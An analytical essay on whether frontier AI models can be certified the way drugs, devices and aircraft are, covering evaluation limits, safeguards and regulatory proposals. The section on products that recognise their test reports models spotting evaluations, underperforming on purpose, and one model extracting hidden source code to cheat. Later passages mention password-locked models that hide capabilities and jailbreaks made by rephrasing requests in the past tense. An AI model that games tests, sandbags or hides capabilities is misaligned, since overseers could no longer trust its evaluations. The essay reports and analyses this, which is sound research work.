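Before a regulator can approve a product, it has to decide what the approval applies to. A drug approval applies to a molecule, a medical device approval to a particular device, and an aircraft approval to a design, so one certificate covers every plane built to that design. Intended use is the purpose, users and conditions for which the maker tests the product and the regulator permits it.

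Defining the product and its intended use keeps testing to a manageable size. A company with a new drug for high blood pressure tests one molecule, at a few doses, in people with high blood pressure. It does not have to find out whether the drug also helps with migraine. Similarly, the maker of a small plane for ordinary flying does not have to show that the plane can withstand aerobatics.

### How the label limits the tests

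American law defines a medical device's intended use by the intent of those responsible for its label. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), this intent is "objective", so officials can infer it from labels, advertisements, conversations with customers, and the device's design and distribution. A maker therefore cannot avoid testing by not saying what its product is for.

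The FDA first determines a new device's intended use when it reviews the device before sale. FDA Law Blog's *Proposed Changes to the Device Intended Use Regulation* (2017) explains that the agency relies mainly on the maker's application, especially the draft label, so the label largely determines what evidence the maker needs. If a company claims only that its software works for people over 60, the FDA checks that claim and, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, does not urge the company to extend the software to other groups. But a narrow label also restricts the company, because a maker whose real purpose differs from the approved one may face civil or criminal penalties, according to the National Law Review.

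### What changes with a general-purpose model

The developer of a frontier model could also write a label, perhaps "for answering questions and carrying out tasks on a computer". This would be accurate but would exclude almost no uses, so a tester would not know where to stop. Directions for use would be just as difficult to write. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical devices; adequate directions for use* requires directions that let a layman use a device safely for its intended purposes, and nobody could write those for a product with so many purposes.

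Regulators can approve a product that has many uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives the example of general software for dispensing drugs, which a regulator can review before sale because experts agree on how it could hurt people and it can only do so once it reaches customers. Gene editing also has many uses, but the FDA makes developers specify which one they intend and allows trials on people in only a few cases. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, offer all the uses of a model at once, and experts don't yet agree on how it could cause harm.

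The regulated unit is no easier to define. Carpenter and Ezell point out that anyone in the distribution chain can fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) or change its harness, and a regulator would have to decide which of these changes create a new product. It is also not obvious that a second model should count as new if a developer trains it with much the same design and data as an approved one.

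Carpenter and Ezell use the term "deployer" for a firm that offers a model to the public, whether or not it trained the model. A deployer may add its own safeguards and monitoring, which affect how dangerous the product is. A regulator might therefore want to approve the deployer's choices as well as the developer's. If the developer has published the weights, there may be thousands of deployers, many of them unknown to the regulator.

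These problems were mostly theoretical when Carpenter and Ezell wrote in 2024, but two releases in September 2026 provide concrete examples.

### GPT-6 Astra: two scores on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. It published both scores on the same day.

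In its Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations instead of losing the early part. The change of harness affected scores more than the reasoning effort setting did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, far above its best score in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

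OpenAI had found the same effect two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI benefits from the higher figure, but it has a fair argument that these settings match the way people use its models in ChatGPT. ARC Prize defends both harnesses, the Standard one because it compares models from different companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter because it shows what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it.

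The scores are easy to misuse without this information. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article from the technology news site TNW, traces a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. TNW had made the same faulty comparison in its own coverage.

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure anything dangerous, but suppose a regulator refused any model that scored above 80% on some test of a dangerous skill, and that the scores varied with the harness as they did here. Astra would pass in the Standard harness and fail in the Provider Adapter, so a certificate for "GPT-6 Astra" would be meaningless unless it named the harness. A certificate for the Standard harness would not apply to the product in ChatGPT. One for OpenAI's own settings would be more useful, but it still would not apply to a customer who built a better harness. ARC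 Prize also tested Astra in a third harness where it could run its own code, and the model wrote map readers, planners and search programs for the games.

A drug's approval is similarly limited to a particular dose and form. But patients cannot easily make a drug stronger, whereas software developers routinely build harnesses that can make a model more capable.

### Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1: one model under two names

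On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on testing the model. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards against misuse in fields such as biology and computer security. Mythos has looser safeguards and is for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

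When someone sends Fable a request, an automated probe checks the model's internal activity for signs that the subject is hacking. If it finds any, a separate AI model helps to decide whether to block the exchange. If the exchange is blocked, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. In Anthropic's tests, these safeguards came on so consistently that Fable performed almost the same as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks. The company therefore published no hacking results for Fable. The results in the card are for Mythos with its safeguards off, because Anthropic wanted to know what the underlying model could do.

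That is a sensible way to assess the risk, but it makes it hard to say what the regulator should certify. If a certificate applied to the weights, Fable and Mythos would have to pass or fail together. The regulator would have to keep Fable from the public because of what Mythos can do, or let anyone have Mythos because Fable is well protected. Separate certificates would avoid this, but Fable's would have to cover the probe, the second AI model and Opus 4.8, since a fault in any of them would change the product. Fable's certificate would also depend on how well the safeguards resist attack. Anthropic says getting round them is extremely difficult but not impossible.

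A certificate for Mythos would need to state who may use it. It would be closer to a drug label than anything Fable has, because permission to use Mythos depends on the user and, to some extent, on the purpose. Vetted life scientists, for example, get looser safeguards in biology. The limit on who may use Mythos is already slightly unclear, because any business on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can buy Claude Security, which uses Mythos to look for weaknesses in the customer's software.

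*Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator issue a "deployment card" after a model passes its tests, setting out how the developer could lawfully release it and which safety measures had to stay in place. For Fable, the card might list the weights, the safeguards, the fallback model and the harnesses that the developer had tested. The more precise the card, the more often an ordinary product change would require a new one.

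### The reply from off-label prescribing

A supporter of drug-style approval can object that medicine does not confine products to their intended use either. Once the FDA has approved a drug, doctors may lawfully prescribe it for other purposes. This off-label use is common, and the approval system has survived it. Perhaps a regulator could likewise approve a model for a few uses it had examined and accept that people would find others.

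This objection defeats any argument that approval works only when the regulator can foresee every use. American law openly allows for off-label use. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a firm is not considered to intend an unapproved use of its device merely because it knows that health professionals use the device that way. FDA Law Blog describes the FDA and the medical profession as sharing responsibility for the safety of devices.

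But this sharing only works if there is a profession to share with. A doctor needs a licence, usually knows the patient's history and can stop the treatment if it goes wrong. An injured patient may be able to sue. Carpenter and Ezell argue that prescribers' professional standing and liability for harm both regulate a drug after its approval. They think similar institutions for AI are still at an early stage. Most people who use a frontier model have no licence to lose, and they use it without going through a professional. A few will be trying to cause harm, while a doctor who prescribes off-label is normally trying to help the patient.

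A drug used off-label has still passed trials for at least one purpose, so doctors know something about its side effects and safe doses. Its maker generally cannot promote it for purposes the FDA has not approved. AI developers advertise the range of things their models can do. If the law treated most of those uses as off-label, it would have to stop developers from promoting them or abandon much of the reason for having a label.

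Anthropic's vetting of Mythos users is a partial substitute for prescribers. The company can withhold the more dangerous version from people it hasn't vetted, much as a pharmacist would refuse to sell a restricted drug. However, the company also profits from the customers it vets, and no outside body can disqualify a bad customer. General users get Fable, which has no equivalent of a prescriber. The comparison with medicine would be much closer if a law licensed users of the most dangerous versions and made them liable for misuse.

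### Computing power or forbidden abilities as the boundary

If intended use cannot limit what the regulator has to review, another criterion is needed. *Certified Safe* proposes the amount of computation used in training. Any developer planning a training run above a set threshold would need permission before starting. A major advantage is that developers can estimate this amount before the model exists, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do or who will want it.

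The threshold may still cover the wrong models. *Certified Safe* lists among the scheme's main challenges that the threshold might not filter out safe models, and calls for research on better filters. It also notes that a reporting threshold in the 2023 American executive order was so high that no model at the time reached it. Carpenter and Ezell report complaints that such definitions cover too much or too little. Even a perfect threshold would only identify which models to examine. The regulator would still have to determine what to test them for, which in drug regulation follows from the drug's intended use.

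A regulator could instead list forbidden abilities rather than permitted uses. Sam Altman proposed a test of this kind, for whether a model can copy itself and escape. The list could be short, and developers would not have to predict what customers would do with the model. This seems more promising for the gravest risks, but the regulator would still have to decide whether the ban applied to the weights or to the product.

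Anthropic judged that its latest model, Fable, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It released Fable to the public anyway, with safeguards meant to block that help. A politician could describe either of two very different laws as a ban on AI that helps people make biological weapons. One would ban any model that has the ability, and would have kept Fable off the market. The other would ban only giving the public access to the ability, and would have allowed the release provided the safeguards held.

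### The European division between models and systems

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets separate duties for general-purpose models and for AI systems, meaning the products that people use. The duties for a system depend heavily on its intended purpose, which the Act, like American device law, bases on the instructions and sales material. Software for choosing job applicants, for instance, is high-risk, and Carpenter and Ezell note that high-risk products must be assessed against standards before release. The duties for general-purpose models apply however the models are later used, and are stricter for the most capable models, which the Act identifies partly by the amount of computation used in training.

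This fits the two cases from September fairly well. Astra's harness would be part of the system, and Fable and Mythos could be two systems built on one model. The Act also addresses part of the problem with deployers. A company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants, takes on the maker's duties for that use. Similarly, under American device law, a seller who intends a device for new uses must supply new labelling.

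The European rule on modified models is less convincing because it relies mainly on computation, which is a poor guide to how much a modification changes the risk. The European Commission's guidance treats a modified model as new, with the modifier as its provider, mainly when the modification uses a large amount of computation compared with the original training. This spares the many small firms that fine-tune a model for their own customers, and it gives them a figure they can calculate. But someone can remove a downloaded model's refusals with very little further training, and switching Astra from one harness to the other took none.

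The EU can tolerate a rough boundary because it does not require developers to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model. If a risky modification falls below the boundary, the modifier escapes some duties to document and assess it, although the original developer still has its own. If models needed approval before sale, as drugs do, the same boundary would determine whether a firm could sell a modified model without approval. Developers would then have a strong reason to present each new model as a small modification of one the regulator had already approved.

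## Measuring risk in clinical trials and model evaluations

A regulator needs to know how often a product does harm. A clinical trial estimates that rate with a margin of error. A capability evaluation also produces a rate, such as 6 network takeovers in 10 attempts, but it measures how often a model succeeds at a set task, not how often it does harm.

### What makes a trial informative

Researchers fix a trial's endpoint in advance so that they can't later pick whichever result looks good by chance. Suppose a company tests a useless drug, measures 20 independent outcomes and reports the best one. If each outcome has a 5% chance of looking good by accident, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

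Capability evaluations usually meet this condition. In the simulated network attack, for example, the model either gains full control or doesn't. But the outcome that matters is a real attack, so the score is a surrogate. Using a surrogate isn't in itself a reason to reject a test. Carpenter and Ezell note that in some fields most or all new drugs now win approval on surrogates, although researchers still argue about whether this is wise. Some AI tests, however, don't even measure the skill they are named after. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model can often answer a multiple-choice question correctly by using a shortcut.

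A trial also needs a comparison group, since many patients get better without treatment. Researchers randomly assign patients to the new drug or to something else, often a placebo. This makes the groups alike on average, even in traits nobody recorded, so any difference too large to be chance must come from the drug. Most capability evaluations have no comparison group. If a model solves 73% of a set of hacking puzzles, evaluators still don't know how many a person with a search engine would have solved, and the risk the model adds is the difference between the two.

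Drug researchers know roughly which harms to look for, and they choose patients who resemble the people who will later take the drug. Both are harder for testers of AI models. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained models further to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, yet they scored about the same on standard tests as more reliable models. The test questions were evidently too unlike the questions that led to the errors.

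### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a trial ends without a single case of some feared harm. The true rate may still be above zero, and a short calculation gives a limit on how far above. Let p be the chance of harm to any one patient, and assume that what happens to one patient doesn't affect another. The chance that n patients all escape harm is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

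(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 1 in 1,000. A side effect that affects 1 patient in 10,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing in a trial of that size. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of harm after a drug goes on sale.

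If a developer tries 10,000 test prompts and none produces a dangerous answer, the bound is 3 in 10,000, tighter than the one for the drug. If the public sends the model a billion requests a day, that bound allows as many as 300,000 dangerous answers a day. The real number might be zero, but this test can't establish that. To bring the bound down to one a day, the developer would need 3 billion test prompts with no dangerous answers. Similarly, an aircraft maker would need 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure to prove by testing alone that it meets the target of one in a billion.

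These numbers are fairly favorable to the developer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual size of a test set as hundreds to thousands of prompts, compared with billions of queries a day in use. The paper proposes a way to forecast rarer failures from the same prompts. A model's answers vary, so a prompt that it refuses once may get a harmful answer on the five-hundredth try. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful answer for every prompt in the test set, take the ten highest and extend the trend to much larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

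This is an improvement on counting failures. However, they demonstrated the method over at most a thousandfold increase in prompts, and going from 10,000 to a billion is a hundred-thousandfold one. They also assume that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt to the model's replies.

Attackers adapt, which also breaks the rule of three. Patients don't try to have side effects, but a hostile user looks for prompts on which the model fails. Suppose one in a million of the prompts people might write gets past a model's safeguards. A random sample of 10,000 would miss all of them 99% of the time. A determined user who changes the wording after each refusal could find one much sooner and post it online, and everyone who copied it would then succeed almost every time. The test prompts would no longer represent real use, and the failures would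 no longer be independent of one another. Bengio and colleagues report that simply putting a harmful request in the past tense has defeated some models' safety training.

If a model answers a series of ordinary prompts without failing, that is evidence about accidents but only weak evidence about attacks. For attacks, it makes more sense to measure how much effort an attacker needs to succeed, as Britain's AI Security Institute does when it records how long its red-teamers take to find a universal jailbreak. But a regulator could not convert those hours into a rate of harm without knowing how many attackers there are and how hard they will try.

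### A randomised trial in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested AI models much as drug companies test medicines. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, they asked whether models help beginners do laboratory work of the kind needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and gave the other 77 access to both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught either group how to do the experiments, and the virus they worked with was harmless.

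The design had most of the features that make a drug trial informative. Hong and colleagues registered the endpoint before the work began, and it required a participant to complete three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). The participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who judged their samples did not, because two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed them. The researchers changed the threshold for success in producing the virus after the trial had ended but before they knew who was in which group, so they could not have used the change to favour either group.

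Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore does not prove that the models gave no help.

The results for individual tasks suggest that AI helped somewhat. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval is wide enough that AI could have lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.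 The researchers chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the endpoint they had registered.

The trial is also one of the few checks on whether written tests are a good surrogate for how much a model helps a beginner in the lab. Leading models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, but both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The users may be partly at fault, since 40% of those with AI never showed a model a photograph of their work. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

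The trial's results are much harder to apply to later models. The product changed even during the eight weeks, because participants got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as soon as these came out, whereas a drug company would not change the molecule halfway through a trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, particularly with better tools. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to beginners using mid-2025 models after four hours of training in how to use them. It doesn't contradict Anthropic's judgement in September 2026 that its newest model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon.

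The trial could also overstate the risk, because participants did separate tasks in a fully equipped laboratory, whereas a real attacker would have to obtain the materials and combine the steps. The result for the group without AI may stay useful the longest. About one beginner in 15 completed the core tasks in eight weeks with only the internet, and researchers planning a trial of newer models can use that figure to choose an easier endpoint or recruit more people. They would still have to repeat the trial for each important release and finish before the next one replaced it.

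### Products that recognise their test

Researchers hide group assignments because people who know them may behave differently or judge the results differently. Only people need to be kept unaware, because a drug, unlike some other products, acts the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it.

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that many of its diesel cars contained software that could detect an official emissions test. Regulators ran the test in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and following a set pattern of speeds. When the software detected signs of this, such as a steering wheel that hardly moved, it turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy without needing to understand the software. They put portable instruments in the cars, measured the exhaust on the road, and compared the results with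 laboratory measurements of the same cars.

AI models can also often recognise tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records came from evaluations and which came from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.8 means that, given one record of each kind, the model would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 80% of the time. Within each company's range, the newest model did best.

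This measures what models can recognise when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it. There is direct evidence on unprompted thinking in the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of its runs on some tests. In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published similar examples from OpenAI's o3. Bengio and colleagues reproduce one in which o3, given a list of unrealistic tasks, wrote "These tasks do not make sense" and wondered if it was being tested on whether it would falsely mark them complete.

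Evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test comes mostly from artificial experiments. In some, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. In others, researchers altered the internal activity that corresponds to recognising a test, and the model's behaviour on safety tests changed. These experiments show that the problem can occur, but not how often it has distorted a real pre-deployment test.

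The comparison with Volkswagen is useful, but it makes testing AI look easier than it is in two ways. Engineers wrote the emissions software on purpose, so investigators could look for it and prosecutors could hold people responsible. A model may learn in training to behave differently when tested, without anyone intending it. The direction of the error was also obvious with the cars, which polluted more than the tests showed. A model that detects a test might behave better than usual, or it might behave worse because it treats the simulation as having no real consequences. It might also do badly on purpose in a capability test, or cheat to do well.

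METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The cheating made it hard to measure Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving out the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270.

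A trial's designers face a similar decision about patients who drop out or break the rules. Hong and colleagues, for example, counted people who left early as not having finished. METR also set its rule in advance, but did not regard even the 11.3-hour figure as a robust measurement. That caution seems right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting every cheat as a failure could make a dangerous model look weak. METR instead relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, and on the general trend, to conclude that Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models.

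METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. It added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Volkswagen's laboratory results were ambiguous in the same way, since either a clean engine or the software could have produced them, and only the road measurements showed which one had.

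Before release, a developer can try to estimate how a model will behave in real use. Researchers at OpenAI have proposed taking real conversations, removing the last reply and having the new model write its own. Li and colleagues tried this and found that traces of the older model's style in the earlier messages affected whether a model judged the conversation to be real, even after they replaced nine messages. After release, the developer can monitor actual use if it has kept the weights private. This should work for common faults, such as bad medical advice. It offers much less protection against the model helping someone build a biological weapon, because genuine attempts are rare and nobody would want to wait for one to measure the risk.

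### Harms that nobody can list

All these methods assume that the tester knows what to count. Carpenter and Ezell's doubts about this rest on two ideas from economics. Harms that people can list but can't assign probabilities to involve the uncertainty Frank Knight described in 1921. Harms that nobody has thought of fall under what John Kay and Mervyn King call radical uncertainty. The rule of three doesn't help with these. A tester who finds no weapons instructions in 10,000 answers can use it to put an upper limit on the rate of that harm, but not on the rate of any other.

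Drug testers can draw on long experience, including a branch of medicine that studies how cancer drugs affect the heart. AI testers rely more on imagination, which can miss serious risks. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of banking stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which checked whether institutions would survive various shocks but didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also warn that being able to imagine AI ending the world doesn't justify the strictest possible rule, and that any estimate of such a danger should allow for what people would do to prevent it.

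Supporters of approval for AI can reply that drug testing didn't begin with settled methods either. According to *Certified Safe*, the company that sold Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937 had tested it for flavour, appearance and fragrance. Congress then gave the FDA the power to refuse unsafe drugs, though only within 60 days, long before reliable trials existed. Carpenter and Ezell describe how the modern trial developed over decades, alongside advances in statistics, pharmacology and cancer research.

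Regulators can require tests before they have perfect ones, but Elixir Sulfanilamide is an awkward example of this because a suitable test already existed. When patients began to die, a laboratory of the American Medical Association tested the medicine for toxicity and found the poison. The company hadn't run such a test. The law of 1938 could therefore require tests that chemists already knew how to do. A law on AI could do the same with simulated attacks, red-teaming and perhaps trials like the one by Hong and colleagues, but no laboratory has a ready test for a catastrophe that has never happened. Drug researchers also had decades to study how medicines damage the same human liver, while each new generation of AI models may fail differently from the last.

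## Aircraft type certification and its proposed AI version

Flight tests alone can't prove that a new aircraft will almost never crash, so the FAA and the manufacturer agree on a long list of requirements for the design, and the manufacturer demonstrates that it meets each one. This approach also looks attractive for frontier models, which pose a similar measurement problem, but it depends on someone being able to write the list of requirements.

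### From the application to the finished aircraft

A maker usually talks to the FAA while the aircraft is still an idea, then submits a formal application. They then settle the certification basis, the list of requirements that the design must meet. Most of these requirements come from standing federal rules, which contain thousands for large airliners. *Certified Safe* gives examples of how specific they are. Once a twin-engined airliner is 400 feet above the runway, it must be able to keep climbing at a gradient of at least 1.2% with one engine out. Its emergency lights must stay bright enough for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. A flight attendant must have a way into the cockpit in case the pilots collapse.

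The FAA adds special conditions for aircraft features that officials hadn't foreseen when they wrote the standing rules. The Airbus A380, the world's largest passenger aircraft, had 32 special conditions, including one on the stairways between its decks.

The maker and the FAA also agree on how to show that the design meets each requirement on the list. For many common requirements, the FAA publishes advisory circulars describing tests and analyses it will accept. The maker sets out its methods in a certification plan, which should be complete enough for the FAA to see that the design will meet every requirement if all the tests succeed.

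The decisive tests begin only then. Devanney, a critic of American nuclear regulation who wants it to work more like the FAA, stresses that an aircraft maker knows from the start what counts as success and that the FAA doesn't change the rules halfway. A fixed list also protects the public, because the maker can't pick an easier standard after seeing its results. Because the regulator is involved during design, it can object to a feature when fixing it only requires changing a drawing.

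The maker proves some items by calculation and others by experiment. According to Devanney, engineers load one airframe to at least 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service, and put another through three times as many simulated flights as it should make in its lifetime. They break off an engine's fan blade at full power to check that the casing contains the debris. Prototypes then fly through manoeuvres and failures that should never occur in ordinary use. The FAA repeats a sample of the tests and has its own pilots fly the aircraft, though it also lets some of the maker's employees make findings on its behalf.

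If the design complies, the FAA issues the maker a type certificate. A production certificate covers the factory, to make sure the aircraft it builds match the approved design. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which is nearly automatic if it was built under a production certificate, although the FAA may still inspect it. The FAA can therefore examine a design closely once and rely on the factory to copy it.

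### The same steps for a frontier model

*Certified Safe*, published in August 2024, is the fullest attempt to adapt aircraft type certification to AI. It proposes a Federal AI Administration, perhaps within the Department of Energy, that would certify models, while other rules would cover the products built on them.

A developer would first report how much computation it planned to use in training. Any project above 10^26 operations would enter the process, and the regulator could include smaller ones with unusual designs. A board of officials and independent experts would then oversee the project.

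Next, the developer would need permission to start training. This is very different from aviation, where a maker can build a prototype before it has a certificate. The main reason is that the model could be stolen as soon as it exists. In its application, the developer would describe the model's design, its training data and the security of the data centres. It would also predict the model's scores at several points during training, with margins of error. A developer that overestimated the model's ability would have to pay for precautions it didn't need, and its training might be paused if the estimate was too low.

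During training, the developer would test saved copies of the model and compare the results with these predictions. If the model already matched the best existing models a third of the way through training and seemed likely to improve much further, the regulator could halt the run. Such predictions are only partly reliable. Developers can forecast a model's average error from the amount of computation used, but particular skills sometimes appear abruptly.

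Meanwhile, the regulator would write the certification basis and the developer would plan experiments to match. Aviation finishes this planning before testing starts. *Certified Safe* lets the planning overlap with training to save time and let the regulator respond to what the model does. For example, if the model learned to browse the web by itself, a special condition might require it to obey websites' instructions about which pages automated programs may visit.

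The overlap weakens one of the best features of aircraft certification, because the people negotiating the certification basis would have seen early test results. The basis would still be complete before the decisive tests, but a developer could argue for requirements that its model was likely to pass. The FAA has less of this problem because most of its requirements are in force before a manufacturer applies. A new AI regulator would have no existing code of requirements, so nearly every requirement would at first be a special condition.

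After training, the developer would run the experiments for each requirement. The regulator would have full access to the model, repeat a secret sample of the developer's tests and run private tests of its own. For requirements too abstract for a single test, the developer would write a safety case. If a model failed, the developer could offer more evidence, change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask to release it in a more limited way.

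A successful developer would get the deployment card, which sets the conditions for lawful release, along with instructions for repeated testing, incident reports and inspections afterwards. The closest equivalent of a production certificate would be approval of the data centres that train and run the model. The airworthiness certificate has no real counterpart, since copies of a file are identical, but the regulator would still have to check that customers were getting the certified file.

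*Certified Safe* doesn't supply the requirements themselves. It reasonably says that a sufficient list would probably be longer than the whole report, but the FAA's process depends mostly on having such a list. One of the paper's few concrete suggestions is to require a low rate of harmful answers on a test of social bias. That would be easy to check, but it has little to do with the theft, weapons and loss of control that the scheme is mainly meant to prevent.

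### Obstacles of effort and obstacles of knowledge

*Certified Safe* rates twelve challenges and calls five of them "deep", meaning that approval can't succeed without a lot more work on them. The five are secret or unapproved deployment, writing a complete list of requirements, finding reliable experiments for each requirement, the weakness of the computation threshold, and the burden on American developers. Some of these need money and staff, while others depend on discoveries that can't be scheduled.

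The burden on developers depends mostly on effort. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, even as approvals rose. An AI regulator could presumably also get faster with practice, though people would still disagree about how much delay is acceptable.

Preventing secret deployment is also largely a matter of effort. A developer might use an uncertified model internally, out of customers' sight. Inspections would help, as would rewards for employees who report such use. *Certified Safe* notes that the American securities regulator awarded more than $500 million to whistleblowers in 2021. There is also a technical difficulty, because researchers have shown that a model can be trained to seem weak unless it receives a password. A regulator could therefore have the right model file and still misjudge what the model can do.

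*Certified Safe* cites a forecast that training a model with the abilities implied by the threshold, which cost over $150 million in 2024, would cost $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. The regulator would want to raise the threshold to keep its workload manageable, but also to lower it to catch cheap but dangerous models. Changing the threshold would be easy, but to choose the right one, the regulator would need to know which cheap models are dangerous, and the threshold exists so that it doesn't have to test them all.

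The FAA's method depends most on the list of requirements and the experiments that test compliance, which are also where knowledge is most lacking for AI. Aviation's requirements address known ways for a flight to go wrong. People writing a list for AI may assume that the worst harm so far is about the worst possible, and they may miss harms that arise only when several minor faults combine. A requirement is also useless without a test that can tell a compliant model from a non-compliant one. Even a well-funded, honest regulator with excellent inspectors would have both problems. Research may solve them, but *Certified Safe* can't give a date.

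### Amodei's proposal of 2026

Dario Amodei asked the Senate for mandatory tests in 2023, but he preferred a measurement institute to an aviation-style regulator. In June 2026 he chose the FAA as his model. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI" and said the best comparison, at least for now, is with cars, airplanes or drugs. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test models above a computation threshold. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable.

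His main reason for the change is that the risks have arrived. He says Claude Mythos Preview proved that frontier models have strategic consequences for whole nations. That makes regulation more urgent. He says much less about whether the tests, which he thought immature in 2023, are now good enough.

In a footnote to the essay, Amodei warns that with a fixed list of safety requirements, ones that hardly matter can take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. He says Anthropic has seen this several times with its own voluntary rules. He gives this as a reason for having favoured transparency laws in earlier years, but copying the certification basis for AI today could create the same problem.

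Amodei's proposal partly avoids the problem by naming four areas of risk and leaving the detailed requirements open. Evaluators could then respond to surprises, but developers would know less about what they had to show. Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and in aviation the fixed list of requirements is one of the main ones. His proposal therefore includes a veto like the FAA's, but only some of the method that makes the FAA's veto predictable.

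He also thinks the comparison may not last, and that AI may need stricter rules than aircraft do if it comes to look more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon.

A 2026 Los Angeles Times column, *Of course the government should regulate AI*, objects that AI companies want regulation only if they design it. The columnist points to a recent White House accord, signed by Anthropic among others, that relies on internal controls and outside auditors and doesn't mention government oversight. This is a strong criticism of the accord but a weaker one of Amodei's essay, in which he asks for a government veto over his own company's products.

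### Aviation in the 1920s

An August 2026 column on the news site Semafor compared AI with aviation in the 1920s, when people could fly but often died doing it. Making flight safe took decades of regulation and research. The White House had been asking AI developers to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release, and critics complained that it kept its methods secret. The columnist suspected that it had little to disclose yet. Safety evaluations depend on knowledge from past mistakes, and there have not been many with AI so far.

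This description of what AI testers know seems about right, but it doesn't follow that certification should wait. The American government began issuing type certificates in 1927, when engineers still understood little about why aircraft failed. Those early certificates can't have guaranteed much, but officials could add to the requirements after each accident. The column's point about loss of control is more troubling. If the worst fears about AI are correct, it is the first technology too dangerous to learn about through accidents.

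### How much of aviation's safety comes from certification

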